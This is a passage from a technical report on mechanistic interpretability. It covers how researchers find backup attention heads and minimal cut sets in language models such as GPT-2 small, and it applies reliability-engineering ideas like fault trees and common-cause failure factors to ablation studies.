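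That second result depends on loops. In the circuits that Sharma and Srivastava study, a neuron's state can depend on its own earlier state, so even predicting whether the output neuron will ever fire can take exponentially long. A transformer that predicts a single token has no loops, so each ablation test takes one pass through the network per prompt. The only difficulty is the number of tests.

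The search can still be hard in a network without loops. Later proofs show that many questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks whose signals travel in one direction, are also intractable. For some of these questions, even finding an approximate answer is intractable.

Coherence helps with some of these tasks but not others. In a coherent system, finding every neuron that belongs to all path sets takes only one test per neuron, because each such neuron is a cut set by itself. Ramaswamy's hard cases for that task must therefore be circuits in which silencing more neurons can restore the behaviour. One greedy pass through a coherent system also finds a minimal path set, though not necessarily the smallest one.

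Finding a cut set of a given size can still be hard. Suppose that ablating any five of 144 heads destroys a behaviour, that ablating three or fewer never does, and that at most one set of four does. These conditions can all hold at once, but testing other sets doesn't help a researcher work out which four heads to choose. In the worst case, the researcher has to test all 17 million sets of four.

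Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, found a similar division in a related problem about a classifier's inputs rather than its components. A set of inputs is a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are, and no proper subset does. Fixing more inputs cannot undo the guarantee, so coherence holds by definition. They call an input necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and relevant if it belongs to at least one.

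In one of Capdevielle and Cifuentes's examples, the sufficient reasons are $\{x_2, x_3\}$ and $\{x_2, x_4\}$, so $x_2$ is necessary, like U in the toy system, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are only relevant, like P and B. They prove that necessary inputs can be found efficiently even in neural networks with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, whereas finding relevant ones is hard in general. If the same is true of components, it is easy to show that a head is strictly necessary but hard to show that it could never serve as a backup.

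All these results concern the worst case, as Ramaswamy points out. They don't show that GPT-2 small is a hard case or prevent a researcher from finding all the small cut sets, reducing a known cut set or testing every subset of a short list. Speed is also less of an obstacle than in biology. Ramaswamy notes that most animals have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives, so even one experiment per neuron would take longer than the animal lives. A language model can run on many computers at once, and its weights are the same after every test.

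The name movers and backups are a good candidate for an exhaustive search. Testing all 2,048 subsets of the eleven heads would find every minimal cut set among them for a chosen threshold, and would also reveal any failure of coherence within the group. Adding heads 11.1 and 11.6, the two further candidates that Gong and colleagues found, would raise the number of subsets to 8,192. Adding the two negative name movers as well would raise it to 32,768, which would take about nine hours to test at one second each. The search would still miss any cut set that includes another head, so the result would depend on how well the researcher chose the candidates.

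## Finding backups when exhaustive search is out of reach

Testing every subset of the name movers and backups in GPT-2 small is feasible only because earlier researchers had found the backups. For most behaviours nobody has identified the backups, though a researcher may know a few components that write the answer and suspect that others can replace them. Several methods now rank the candidates with much less computation than exhaustive search, and researchers can then use the ranking to find a cut set with a few more ablations.

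### Conditional co-ablation

Conditional co-ablation, the method of Gong and colleagues, searches for backups by measuring how much each component's effect grows once others have gone:

1. Choose a primary set $S$, the components whose backups you want to find.
2. Run the intact model and record its logits.
3. Ablate each other component $u$ alone and measure how far the logits move.
4. Ablate all of $S$ together and record the new logits.
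5. Ablate each $u$ along with $S$ and measure how far the logits move from those in step 4.
6. Subtract the movement in step 3 from the movement in step 5, and rank the components by the result.

If $z_A$ stands for the logits with the set $A$ ablated, the score is

$$\text{growth}(u) = E\left(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right) - E\left(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

$E$ measures the size of a change in the logits. If $p_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$ and $v_i$ is the change in that token's logit, then

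$$E(v) = \sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i,$$

averaged over the prompts. Likely tokens therefore count for more, and a change that raises every logit equally counts as zero. The measure covers the whole vocabulary, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. The drawback is that it ignores direction. A head that starts to harm the answer after the ablation can score as high as one that starts to help.

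The method takes $2n+2$ runs over the prompts for $n$ candidates. Testing the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the name movers therefore takes 284 runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and scoring them on 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

The toy system shows what the score picks out. Take P as the primary set, add an irrelevant component N, and count the damage as 1 if the behaviour is lost and 0 otherwise:

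| Component | Damage with P present | Further damage with P removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| U | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only B scores above zero. U matters just as much before P's removal as after it, so the subtraction cancels its effect.

If we had chosen U as the primary set, removing it would already have eliminated the behaviour, so every other component would score 0. The method can also miss a backup that has a backup of its own. With two spare components, $B_1$ and $B_2$, removing P and either spare leaves the other to produce the behaviour, so both score 0. Real backups are rarely such perfect substitutes, so removing one along with P usually causes a partial loss that the method can detect.

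### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

The proof that a fully dormant backup can look irrelevant uses a model much like the toy system. Let $q$ be 1 if the primary component works and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a$ be the backup's activation, which is 1 normally and 0 under ablation. Together they write the answer with strength

$$q + (1-q)\,a.$$

In the intact model $q = 1$, so the strength is 1 whatever the value of $a$. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - q = 0$. An irrelevant component whose activation is also 1 has the same gradient and ablation effect, so any score that depends only on activation, gradient and ablation effect rates the two components equally. Once the primary component fails, $q = 0$ and the strength equals $a$, so ablating the backup removes the answer.

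The proof doesn't cover scores that compare components with one another, or that use knowledge of what a component reads. Such scores can work on the intact model, as Gong and colleagues' own results for the eight documented backups in GPT-2 small show. The last column gives the ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head:

| Score | Model state | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
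| Effect of ablating the head alone | intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | both | 0.941 |
| The same growth as a ratio | both | 0.984 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size | intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | intact | 0.96 |

Much of the gain comes from the subtraction, because without it, heads that mattered all along outrank those that matter only after the damage. Correlation with the name movers requires no ablation and does almost as well as conditional co-ablation. Attention to the correct name does slightly better, but using it requires knowing what name movers attend to.

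### How well the ranking holds up

Despite its score of 0.941, the ranking does not give a finished list of backups. Only four of the top eight heads are documented backups, and only six of the top twenty are. The documented list is also an imperfect standard, since several of its heads barely respond when the name movers are removed.

The ranking depends on removing the right components, since removing Gong and colleagues' matched sets of three other heads gave a ROC-AUC of only about 0.40. Removing one unrelated head along with the name movers lowered the ROC-AUC only to 0.92, but removing four unrelated heads with them lowered it to 0.74. Removing fewer name movers did not make the ranking worse. The ROC-AUC was 0.94 with one removed and 0.97 with two.

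The next test was whether the top eight heads can make up for the backups missing from a circuit. Let $r(C)$ be the fall in the logit difference when one removes the name movers from circuit $C$. The incompleteness of $C$ is the gap between $r(C)$ and the same fall in the full model. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups and 0.30 for the documented circuit. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. Choosing heads by a simpler score, the effect of each head once the name movers are gone, reduced it further, to 0.18.

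Gong and colleagues reply that a single number can match for the wrong reasons. They removed each set of eight heads along with the name movers, then compared the logit difference on each prompt with the one they got by removing the name movers and the documented backups. The average distance was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation and 1.71 for the simpler score. This supports their reply, but the distance for eight random heads was 1.24, so the set chosen by conditional co-ablation isn't a close copy of the documented backups.

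The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. For twelve combinations of primary set and prompt type, Gong and colleagues measured how much each head contributed to the repair by freezing it at its normal output after the ablation. The rank correlation between this contribution and their score was positive in eleven cases but averaged only 0.12. It was 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the duplicate token heads.

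They also tested eight models from other families on repeated sequences of random tokens. In each model they removed the four strongest induction heads plus ten more heads chosen by a score. Removing the ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation harmed predictions more than removing ten random heads in all eight models, by an average factor of 6.7. GradDrop, the best gradient-based score in the earlier table, had a slightly higher average of 6.9, and ordinary single ablation did better in three of the models. A score can do well on this test by finding any head that matters, whether or not it is a backup, so the results are little evidence of which method is best at finding backups.

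The researcher also has to supply the primary set. Denoising is one way to find it, since the three name movers in GPT-2 small ranked highest when heads were restored one at a time. Gong and colleagues did not test this approach.

### Removing a circuit and searching again

Another approach is to delete a whole circuit and run the search program on what remains. If the model has a second circuit for the behaviour, the program may find it. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried this with animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should prefer words such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", words such as "storm". They measured this preference as the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

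They searched GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted activations. In each model they chose the smallest circuit that restored at least 85% of the preference. After they removed it, the best circuit in the rest of the model restored less than 0.05%. They then repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-scoring connections:

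| Model | Preference left after ablating the 20 | Best circuit found without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The two columns are almost the same, as expected. When the 20 connections are ablated, the rest of the model is free to compensate but fails to do so. In a coherent system, no part of the remainder can succeed where the whole remainder fails, so the first column already shows that the 20 connections are a cut set, and the second search adds little. Other sets of 20 high-ranking connections were far less important, and ablating them left at least 58% of the preference in place.

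Punzo and colleagues conclude that the connections they identified are necessary. Their result supports this for the 20 connections as a set, but not for each one individually. It also doesn't rule out interchangeable parts in the models. One of the highest-scoring connections carries the input to the first MLP layer. If that connection is among the 20, removing it may be like removing U from the toy system, where P and B can both be intact but lack the input they need. To look for backups later in the model, one would keep this early connection and remove only late components.

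The ablation method also makes it harder for a backup to work, because the removed connections carry activations from the opposite sentence and the backup has to overcome a signal for the wrong kind of noun. Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that a backup might appear with other data or another search objective, or might be too large and diffuse for their method to find.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a very different result for the sentences about Mary and John. They penalised the search for reusing the first circuit's connections instead of deleting that circuit. They found two circuits in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the correct name on every prompt with all other connections set to zero. Another search found a circuit of three connections, but good circuits still existed when any one of the three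 was excluded, so by this measure none of them is strictly necessary.

Deleting the first circuit would probably have hidden the second. Without the first circuit's connections, the model chose the correct name on only 46% of prompts, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. Either some of the 96 shared connections are essential, or other remaining connections interfered. (The search also favoured circuits whose removal harms performance, so a low figure isn't surprising.) A failed search after deletion is therefore weak evidence that a model has only one way to perform a task.

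Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that respond to damage. Their main test measures what each circuit can do with nearly everything else set to zero, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes in the intact model.

### Gradient scores that allow for self-repair

Even testing each component once can take too much compute. If each neuron at each token position counts as a separate component, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion components on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the difference in activation between two prompts by the gradient of the behaviour with respect to that activation.

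Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways this estimate misses important components. First, an attention weight close to 0 or 1 barely responds to a small change in its inputs, so the gradient is tiny even if a large change would matter. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly. Second, a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one of them can hide the component. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an effect of −0.9 through a later layer. The true total is 0.1, but if the method estimates the second effect as −1.0, the total is 0 and the method misses the component.

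Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer with the gradient through that layer set to zero, then averages the absolute values. In this example, blocking the gradient through the opposing layer gives an estimate of 1.0, so the component is still detected. The method takes one backward pass per layer.

GradDrop can help find a primary component that self-repair has hidden, because the repair is an opposing effect through later layers. Kramár and colleagues expect some such benefit but didn't set out to measure it. They judged their method by how well it predicts the effect of single ablations, which is small when repair is strong. A dormant backup is a different problem, since its gradient is already zero in the intact model. Gong and colleagues found that GradDrop reached 0.938 for the backups in GPT-2 small when they subtracted its score in the intact model from its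 score with the name movers removed. Comparing the model with and without its primary components matters more than choosing between gradients and full ablations.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of self-repair inside a single attention head. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that loses access to one position gives more weight to the others. Suppose two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and hold the same information. Blocking either one shifts all the weight to the other, so the output changes only when both are blocked.

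The gradient has the same blind spot. Let $s_j$ be the weight on position $j$, let $a_j$ be the raw score that produces the weight, and let $g_j$ be the sensitivity of the output $z$ to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If every position with a substantial weight holds the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero for those positions and the gradient nearly vanishes. Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, prevents this by spreading the weights more evenly during the backward pass, so that positions with different information contribute to the gradient. It also holds the normalisation scale fixed and corrects for double counting where one input enters a product twice. On a public benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well circuits of various sizes preserve a behaviour, compared with 1.56 for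 the next best method with results for every task. On the benchmark's other measure, GIM was about level with EAP-IG.

GIM estimates what would happen if all the interchangeable positions failed together. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad in which either of two shots would be fatal. Stopping one soldier wouldn't save the victim, yet both soldiers are responsible. They add that the joint effect is the right one to estimate only if a change would affect all the positions at once, which GIM assumes. A part with a high GIM score may therefore belong to some cut set, but the score doesn't show whether the part is a cut set by itself. The correction also applies within a head's attention, so it doesn't show whether one head can replace another.

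### Grouping heads that are active together

Components that share a job may be active on the same inputs, which would let a researcher find groups without choosing a primary set. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) measured how sharply each head focused its attention in each of 2,000 examples and marked each value as above or below that head's median. Xu then used a statistical model to estimate which heads tended to be above their medians on the same examples, and a clustering program to sort the heads into groups. Xu ablated one group in each of five experiments and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

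The clearest success was a group of ten heads in OLMo 1B. Ablating them on ordinary text cut the share of correct next-token predictions from 27.8% to 10.4%, while ablating random heads slightly lowered the model's average loss (its prediction error). Three other groups in OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B also did more damage than random sets, but one, with 25 heads in seven layers, was too diffuse to call a circuit.

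The fifth group came from OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks. The pattern of activity among the group's 22 heads was too strong to be chance, but ablating them improved the model's predictions. Being active together doesn't show that heads help with a behaviour, let alone that one can replace another.

Ablating nine heads in Pythia 1B lowered the correct token's logit by 3.0 but raised the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign of redundancy, with later components rebuilding the output. A simpler explanation is that the other logits fell by a similar amount, which would barely change the loss because it depends only on how the correct token's logit compares with the others. Testing for redundancy would require ablating the suspected later components as well.

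Gong and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the heads whose output size most closely tracked that of the name movers. They ablated the top eight along with the name movers and compared the resulting logit differences with those after ablating the documented backups. The average gap was 1.79, worse than the 1.24 for random heads. Comparing activity takes little compute and can suggest candidates, but confirming them requires ablation.

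### From a ranked list to a minimal cut set

None of these scores identifies a cut set, because none includes a threshold for failure. The following procedure is a proposal that combines a ranking with the pruning step for coherent systems:

1. Fix the prompts, metric, threshold and replacement value, then ablate the primary set. If the behaviour is already lost, go to step 4.
2. Ablate the highest-ranked candidate as well. If this clearly improves the behaviour, restore the candidate and set it aside.
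3. Continue down the list until the behaviour is lost.
4. Prune the ablated set, including the primary components, by restoring its members one at a time as before.
5. Repeat the final ablation, and the restoration of each member, on new prompts.

In the toy system with P as the primary set, B is first on the list and the procedure ends with {P, B}. If an irrelevant component had ranked ahead of B, step 4 would have removed it. If the list had come from single ablations instead, U would have been first, and the procedure would have reduced {P, U} to {U} without testing B.

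Step 2 sets some candidates aside because conditional co-ablation ignores direction. In GPT-2 small, the model still chose the correct name on 78% of prompts after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the top eight heads on their list. Removing the next eight heads instead of the top eight lowered this to 55%. Heads higher on the list therefore don't always cause more damage when removed, and a fixed cut-off such as the top eight could stop too early. A candidate whose ablation makes no difference should stay ablated, since it may be one of several backups that can each do the job alone.

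Recalculating the ranking after adding each new component to the primary set can expose a backup's own backup. The effects on the intact model stay the same, so each new ranking takes only about half as many runs as the first.

For GPT-2 small, the first ranking takes 284 runs. Ablating the primary set and then adding heads one at a time takes nine more runs if the behaviour fails at the eighth addition. Trying to restore each of the eleven ablated heads takes another eleven, for a total of 304. A system that isn't coherent needs further runs to test the smaller subsets.

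Any other minimal cut set must lack at least one member of the first, so one can look for others by keeping each of those members intact in turn and repeating the search. In the toy system, keeping P intact and ablating B and U leads to {U}. If the behaviour survives when everything on the list except one of these members is ablated, then, in a coherent system, every cut set within the list contains that member.

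## Failures with a shared cause

In a common-cause failure, one shared cause disables several components at once. A flood can stop two pumps in the same room, and a technician who services both can make the same mistake on each. A spare gives little protection against such failures, so engineers don't treat a cut set of order two as safer than one of order one solely because two components have to fail instead of one.

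### The beta-factor and alpha-factor models

Suppose each of two pumps fails with probability 0.01 when the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail with probability $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. The beta-factor model instead assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each pump's failures come from causes that disable every pump in the group. If $Q$ is a pump's total probability of failure, then

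$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \left[(1-\beta)\,Q\right]^2 + \beta Q.$$

With $Q = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this is $0.000081 + 0.001$, or about 0.0011. That is eleven times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. A third pump barely helps:

| Pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
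| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

*UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models* (Rowlands and El-Shanawany, 2014) describes the beta factor as the normal approach for Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors. Its weakness is that it assumes every shared failure disables the whole group, while in practice a shared cause might stop only two pumps out of three.

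The alpha-factor model allows for this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, define $\alpha_k$ as the share of failure events in which exactly $k$ of a group's $m$ components fail from the same cause:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of such events. If engineers record 100 failure events in groups of three pumps, and 95 of them involve one pump, four involve two and one involves all three, then $\alpha_2 = 0.04$ and $\alpha_3 = 0.01$.

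Ma and colleagues estimate an $\alpha_2$ of 1.1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, based on data from US nuclear plants for 2006–2020, so the tenth in the example above would be high for these pumps. The figure depends on the cause, and is 3.5% for environmental causes such as debris or extreme temperatures, 1.9% for human error and 1.5% for design faults. Common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, which makes the factors harder to estimate.

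### How analysts look for shared causes

Two guides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describe these models, NUREG/CR-4780 (1988) and NUREG/CR-5485 (1998). In the second, analysts begin by grouping components that could plausibly fail together. According to the NRC's summary, the components in a group usually have a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The analysts then ask what could affect the whole group, such as a common design flaw, an installation error or a faulty maintenance procedure.

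Engineers include a known shared input in the fault tree itself, and use alpha factors for shared causes that the tree leaves out. For example, if one digital controller runs several pumps, its failure stops them all, but Ma and colleagues point out that this is not a common-cause failure in the traditional sense, so the controller goes in the tree.

### What carries over to ablation

The experimenter disables an attention head deliberately, not by chance, so there is no $Q$ to multiply and no $\beta$ to estimate. We can still search for one intervention that disables several alternatives. This report proposes applying that search to language models, and does not take the method from the ablation studies below.

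The structure of the fault tree does carry over. Suppose P and a backup B can each fail for their own reasons, $p$ and $b$, or through a shared cause $C$. The behaviour is lost if

$$(u_p \lor u_C) \land (u_b \lor u_C) \;=\; u_C \lor (u_p \land u_b).$$

This has the same form as the toy system, with $C$ in place of U. A shared cause is therefore a cut set of order one, and a researcher who ablates only P and B will not find it.

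### Upstream heads that feed both branches

The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small are the best-studied candidate for a shared cause. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, ablating all four did about as much damage as ablating all eleven name movers and backups.

Wang and colleagues found that these four heads carry separate signals for which name is repeated and where it first appeared. To separate the signals, they left the sentence unchanged but replaced the heads' output with the output those heads produced on altered sentences.

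| Signal about the position | Signal about the name | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 3.55 |
| correct | random | 2.45 |
| correct | reversed | 1.77 |
| reversed | correct | −0.99 |
| reversed | random | −1.96 |
| reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it preferred the right one before. All eleven name movers and backups are intact, but they don't protect the behaviour because they receive the wrong information. Reversing the signals does more damage than removing the heads, which left a logit difference of 1.26 in Gong's experiment. A fault tree with only "working" and "failed" doesn't distinguish a sensor that gives no reading from one that gives a false reading, so a researcher should state which kind of failure the ablation represents.

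The four heads form a cut set of order one only if the group counts as a single component. The first MLP layer is a clearer case, because ablating it alone reverses the sign of the logit difference. But much of the model depends on that layer's output, so the damage may not be specific to names.

It is less certain that the S-inhibition heads disable the backups as well as the name movers. Without the S-inhibition signal, the name movers may copy the wrong name, which could account for part of the damage. Gong and colleagues also ran conditional co-ablation with other groups as the primary set. If a group feeds the backups, removing it should leave the backups with less to do, so their ablation effects should grow less than those of other heads. The backups ranked below average, as expected, when the induction heads were removed (a ROC-AUC of 0.359, where 0.5 is chance), but above average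 when the S-inhibition heads were removed (0.688).

The score doesn't measure direction, so the backups could have been copying both names, or the wrong one. A more direct test is to ablate the S-inhibition heads first, then the eleven heads as well. If the second ablation hardly lowers the logit difference any further, the first had already disabled both branches.

### Prompts that mislead every alternative

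A shared cause can also be in the prompt. The circuit finds the right name by detecting which name appears twice and choosing the other, so Wang and colleagues wrote passages in which both names appear twice. In one of them, an extra sentence about Mary's day comes between the trip to the store and John's gift. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which the wrong name scored higher rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the logit difference was 3.64 and the wrong name scored higher in 0.4% of cases, so the added length did not cause the drop.

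This test involved no ablation, but the spare name-copying heads still didn't prevent the errors. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which is consistent with a fault in the input that both branches share, though they didn't work out the full mechanism.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made attention uniform and measured the effect on accuracy, both on familiar data and on data from a different distribution. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. One hypothesis it offers is that backup circuits compensate on familiar data but become unreliable when the data changes, though the weak correlation could have other causes. If the hypothesis is right, one change in the data could disable many backups at once, and a cut set found on one kind of prompt might be smaller on another.

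### Shared normalisation

The final normalisation is an unlikely shared cause of total failure, although every component's contribution passes through it. Even to halve the logit difference by rescaling alone, the residual stream would have to double in size.

Normalisation before the earlier layers could have a larger effect, because it changes the input to the heads there. But the backups kept most of their growth when Gong and colleagues froze the scale. Freezing the mean that LayerNorm subtracts as well gave almost the same ranking (0.978 instead of 0.983).

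### A shared direction in the residual stream

Two heads that do the same job may read the same information from the residual stream. If that information lies along a few directions, deleting those directions would cut off both heads. For two perpendicular directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ of length 1, the deletion replaces each state $x$ with

$$x' = x - (v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1 - (v_2 \cdot x)\,v_2.$$

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for such directions using only the models' weights. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the IOI study.) The search measures how well the directions that one component writes to match those that another reads from. If $W$ is the writing matrix and $R$ the reading matrix, the coupling is

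$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert},$$

which lies between 0 and 1. Combining the couplings of all heads gave a pair of directions for each model. Deleting the pair destroyed 82–96% of induction, the copying of whatever followed a word's earlier occurrence, in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so two is a tiny fraction of it.

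Any backups these models have for induction could not restore most of it without the two directions. The result only loosely fits the definition of a cut set of order one, though, because the deletion affects every component that uses those directions. It also doesn't show by itself that the directions serve only induction. Testing that would require comparing the deletion with the removal of other directions that carry as much of the signal, and measuring its effect on unrelated text.

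The couplings could also help find shared inputs before any ablation. One proposal is to rank upstream components by the weaker of their two couplings, to the primary component and to its backup, and ablate the top few. The ranking would only supply candidates because, as Wang notes, the map shows which connections the weights permit, not which ones a model uses on a given text.

### Ablations that disturb the whole model

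The ablation itself can be the shared cause. Suppose a component N computes nothing that a behaviour needs, but ablating it changes the residual stream by a vector of length 4. If P and B both stop working after any disturbance longer than 3, the behaviour disappears and N looks strictly necessary. A replacement value that changed the stream by only 2 would leave the behaviour intact, so {N} is a cut set under the first ablation but not under the second.

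Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can create states that the model never produces. Suppose the model's natural states lie within a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, $1.41r$ from the centre, even though both coordinates came from natural states. In experiments, they found unnatural states after three common kinds of intervention.

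Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally idle. Grant and colleagues demonstrate this with synthetic examples. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) plants such pathways in a pretrained model. The planted pathways have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, so researchers know in advance which interventions will mislead and can test whether a detection method catches them.

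*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes between deleting information and "spoofing", in which the replacement value gives later components false or contradictory information. To reduce spoofing, it replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least. For the median head or MLP layer on the sentences about Mary and John, the remaining change was 11.1% of the change from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. So most of the effect that these three methods measured for a typical component came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. These changes in the predictions need not change which name the model chooses.

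Resample ablation is often a useful check because it inserts a value that the component really produces, though for another sentence. These figures show its limits, since that value can conflict with everything else the model computes from the original sentence.

### Controls for general damage

One control is to ablate a random set of the same size. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) masked either 50 retrieval heads or 50 random heads in two models, then tested the models on school maths problems in four languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

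| Model and language | Intact | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, average | 24.7 | 13.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average | 60.7 | 42.0 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 73.2 | 67.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 48.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |

In English, masking random heads lowered Llama's score by 6 points and masking the retrieval heads lowered it by 52, so most of the damage was specific to the retrieval heads. In Swahili, the drops were 34 and 44 points. Masking almost any 50 heads might therefore have done much of the same damage in Swahili, although without the random-head control the 44-point drop would look like strong evidence for retrieval heads. Each task and language needs its own control.

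Random heads may be in different layers or write smaller outputs than the heads under test. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses a stricter control for image models. It calculates how mean ablation would change a block's output, shuffles the numbers in that change and adds the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size as the original and is added at the same place, but it no longer matches what the block computed.

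In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled version lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. The damage from ablating a single block in MambaVision therefore mostly reflects where the disturbance enters the model. In DeiT-Small, another image model, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled version.

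The MambaVision blocks still matter. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and shuffled changes to the same blocks reproduced much less of this. A researcher who has tested a block alone should therefore repeat the control on the full cut set.

Testing on unrelated text can show whether an ablation has damaged the model more widely. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers along with various sets of eight heads, then measured how far the model's predictions moved on ordinary text, using KL divergence:

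| Removed with the name movers | Correct name chosen | Change on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71% | 0.09 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 78% | 0.14 |
| Next eight by conditional co-ablation | 55% | 0.86 |
| Top eight by GradDrop | 18% | 0.47 |

Removing eight random heads changed predictions on ordinary text by 0.24, more than removing the documented backups did. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of ablating all eleven. The next eight heads are more doubtful, because removing them changed unrelated predictions six times as much as removing the top eight did.

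They also repeated the search for backups with four kinds of replacement: zeros, means, outputs from other prompts and random values with a similar spread. The ROC-AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974, so the ranking didn't depend on using zero ablation.

A part can be necessary for a behaviour even if removing it also makes the model fail on unrelated text. A factory's pumps need electricity, even though cutting the power also stops the lights. A first MLP layer could likewise be necessary for names. If a gentler replacement also destroys the behaviour, and a shuffled change of the same size does much less damage, the behaviour probably depends on the part, even if many other behaviours do too.

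### Pruning, quantisation and fine-tuning

In practice, people change many components at once when they prune a model (remove parts to make it smaller), quantise it (store its weights with less precision) or fine-tune it (train it further). Any of these could damage a primary component and its backup together.

Pruning heads with low individual scores could remove primaries and backups in the same round, because each of the eleven name movers and backups seems to matter little while the others are present. The scoring rule would then be the shared cause of the failure, much like a faulty maintenance procedure applied to every pump.

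Senthil Kumar's method, which combines pruning with training, dropped some of the backups in GPT-2 small but none of the name movers. This suggests that a model can keep its accuracy while losing spare capacity, although the experiment wasn't designed to measure how well the remaining backups compensate.

The studies of name movers and backups described here don't settle the question for quantisation or ordinary fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues, for example, left all weights unchanged. A simple test would measure the logit difference before and after quantisation with nothing ablated, the name movers ablated, the backups ablated, and both ablated. Suppose that after quantisation the intact logit difference stayed near 2.57, but ablating the name movers lowered it by 1.0 instead of 0.28. The model would then have lost much of its protection against failure of the name movers, although its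 behaviour would look unharmed.

Repeating the test on many fine-tuned or randomly pruned copies would also show how often failures actually occur. If 40 copies lost the function of only one group and 10 lost the function of both, $\alpha_2$ would be $10/50 = 0.2$. The value might be quite different if the copies were changed in another way.

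## Ranking components by importance

A list of minimal cut sets shows which combinations of removals destroy a behaviour, but not which component to study, protect or remove first. Engineers set these priorities using importance measures, which give each component a single number. Researchers rank attention heads and neurons for the same reason, and several of their rankings are special cases of the engineers' measures.

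### Four measures on the toy system

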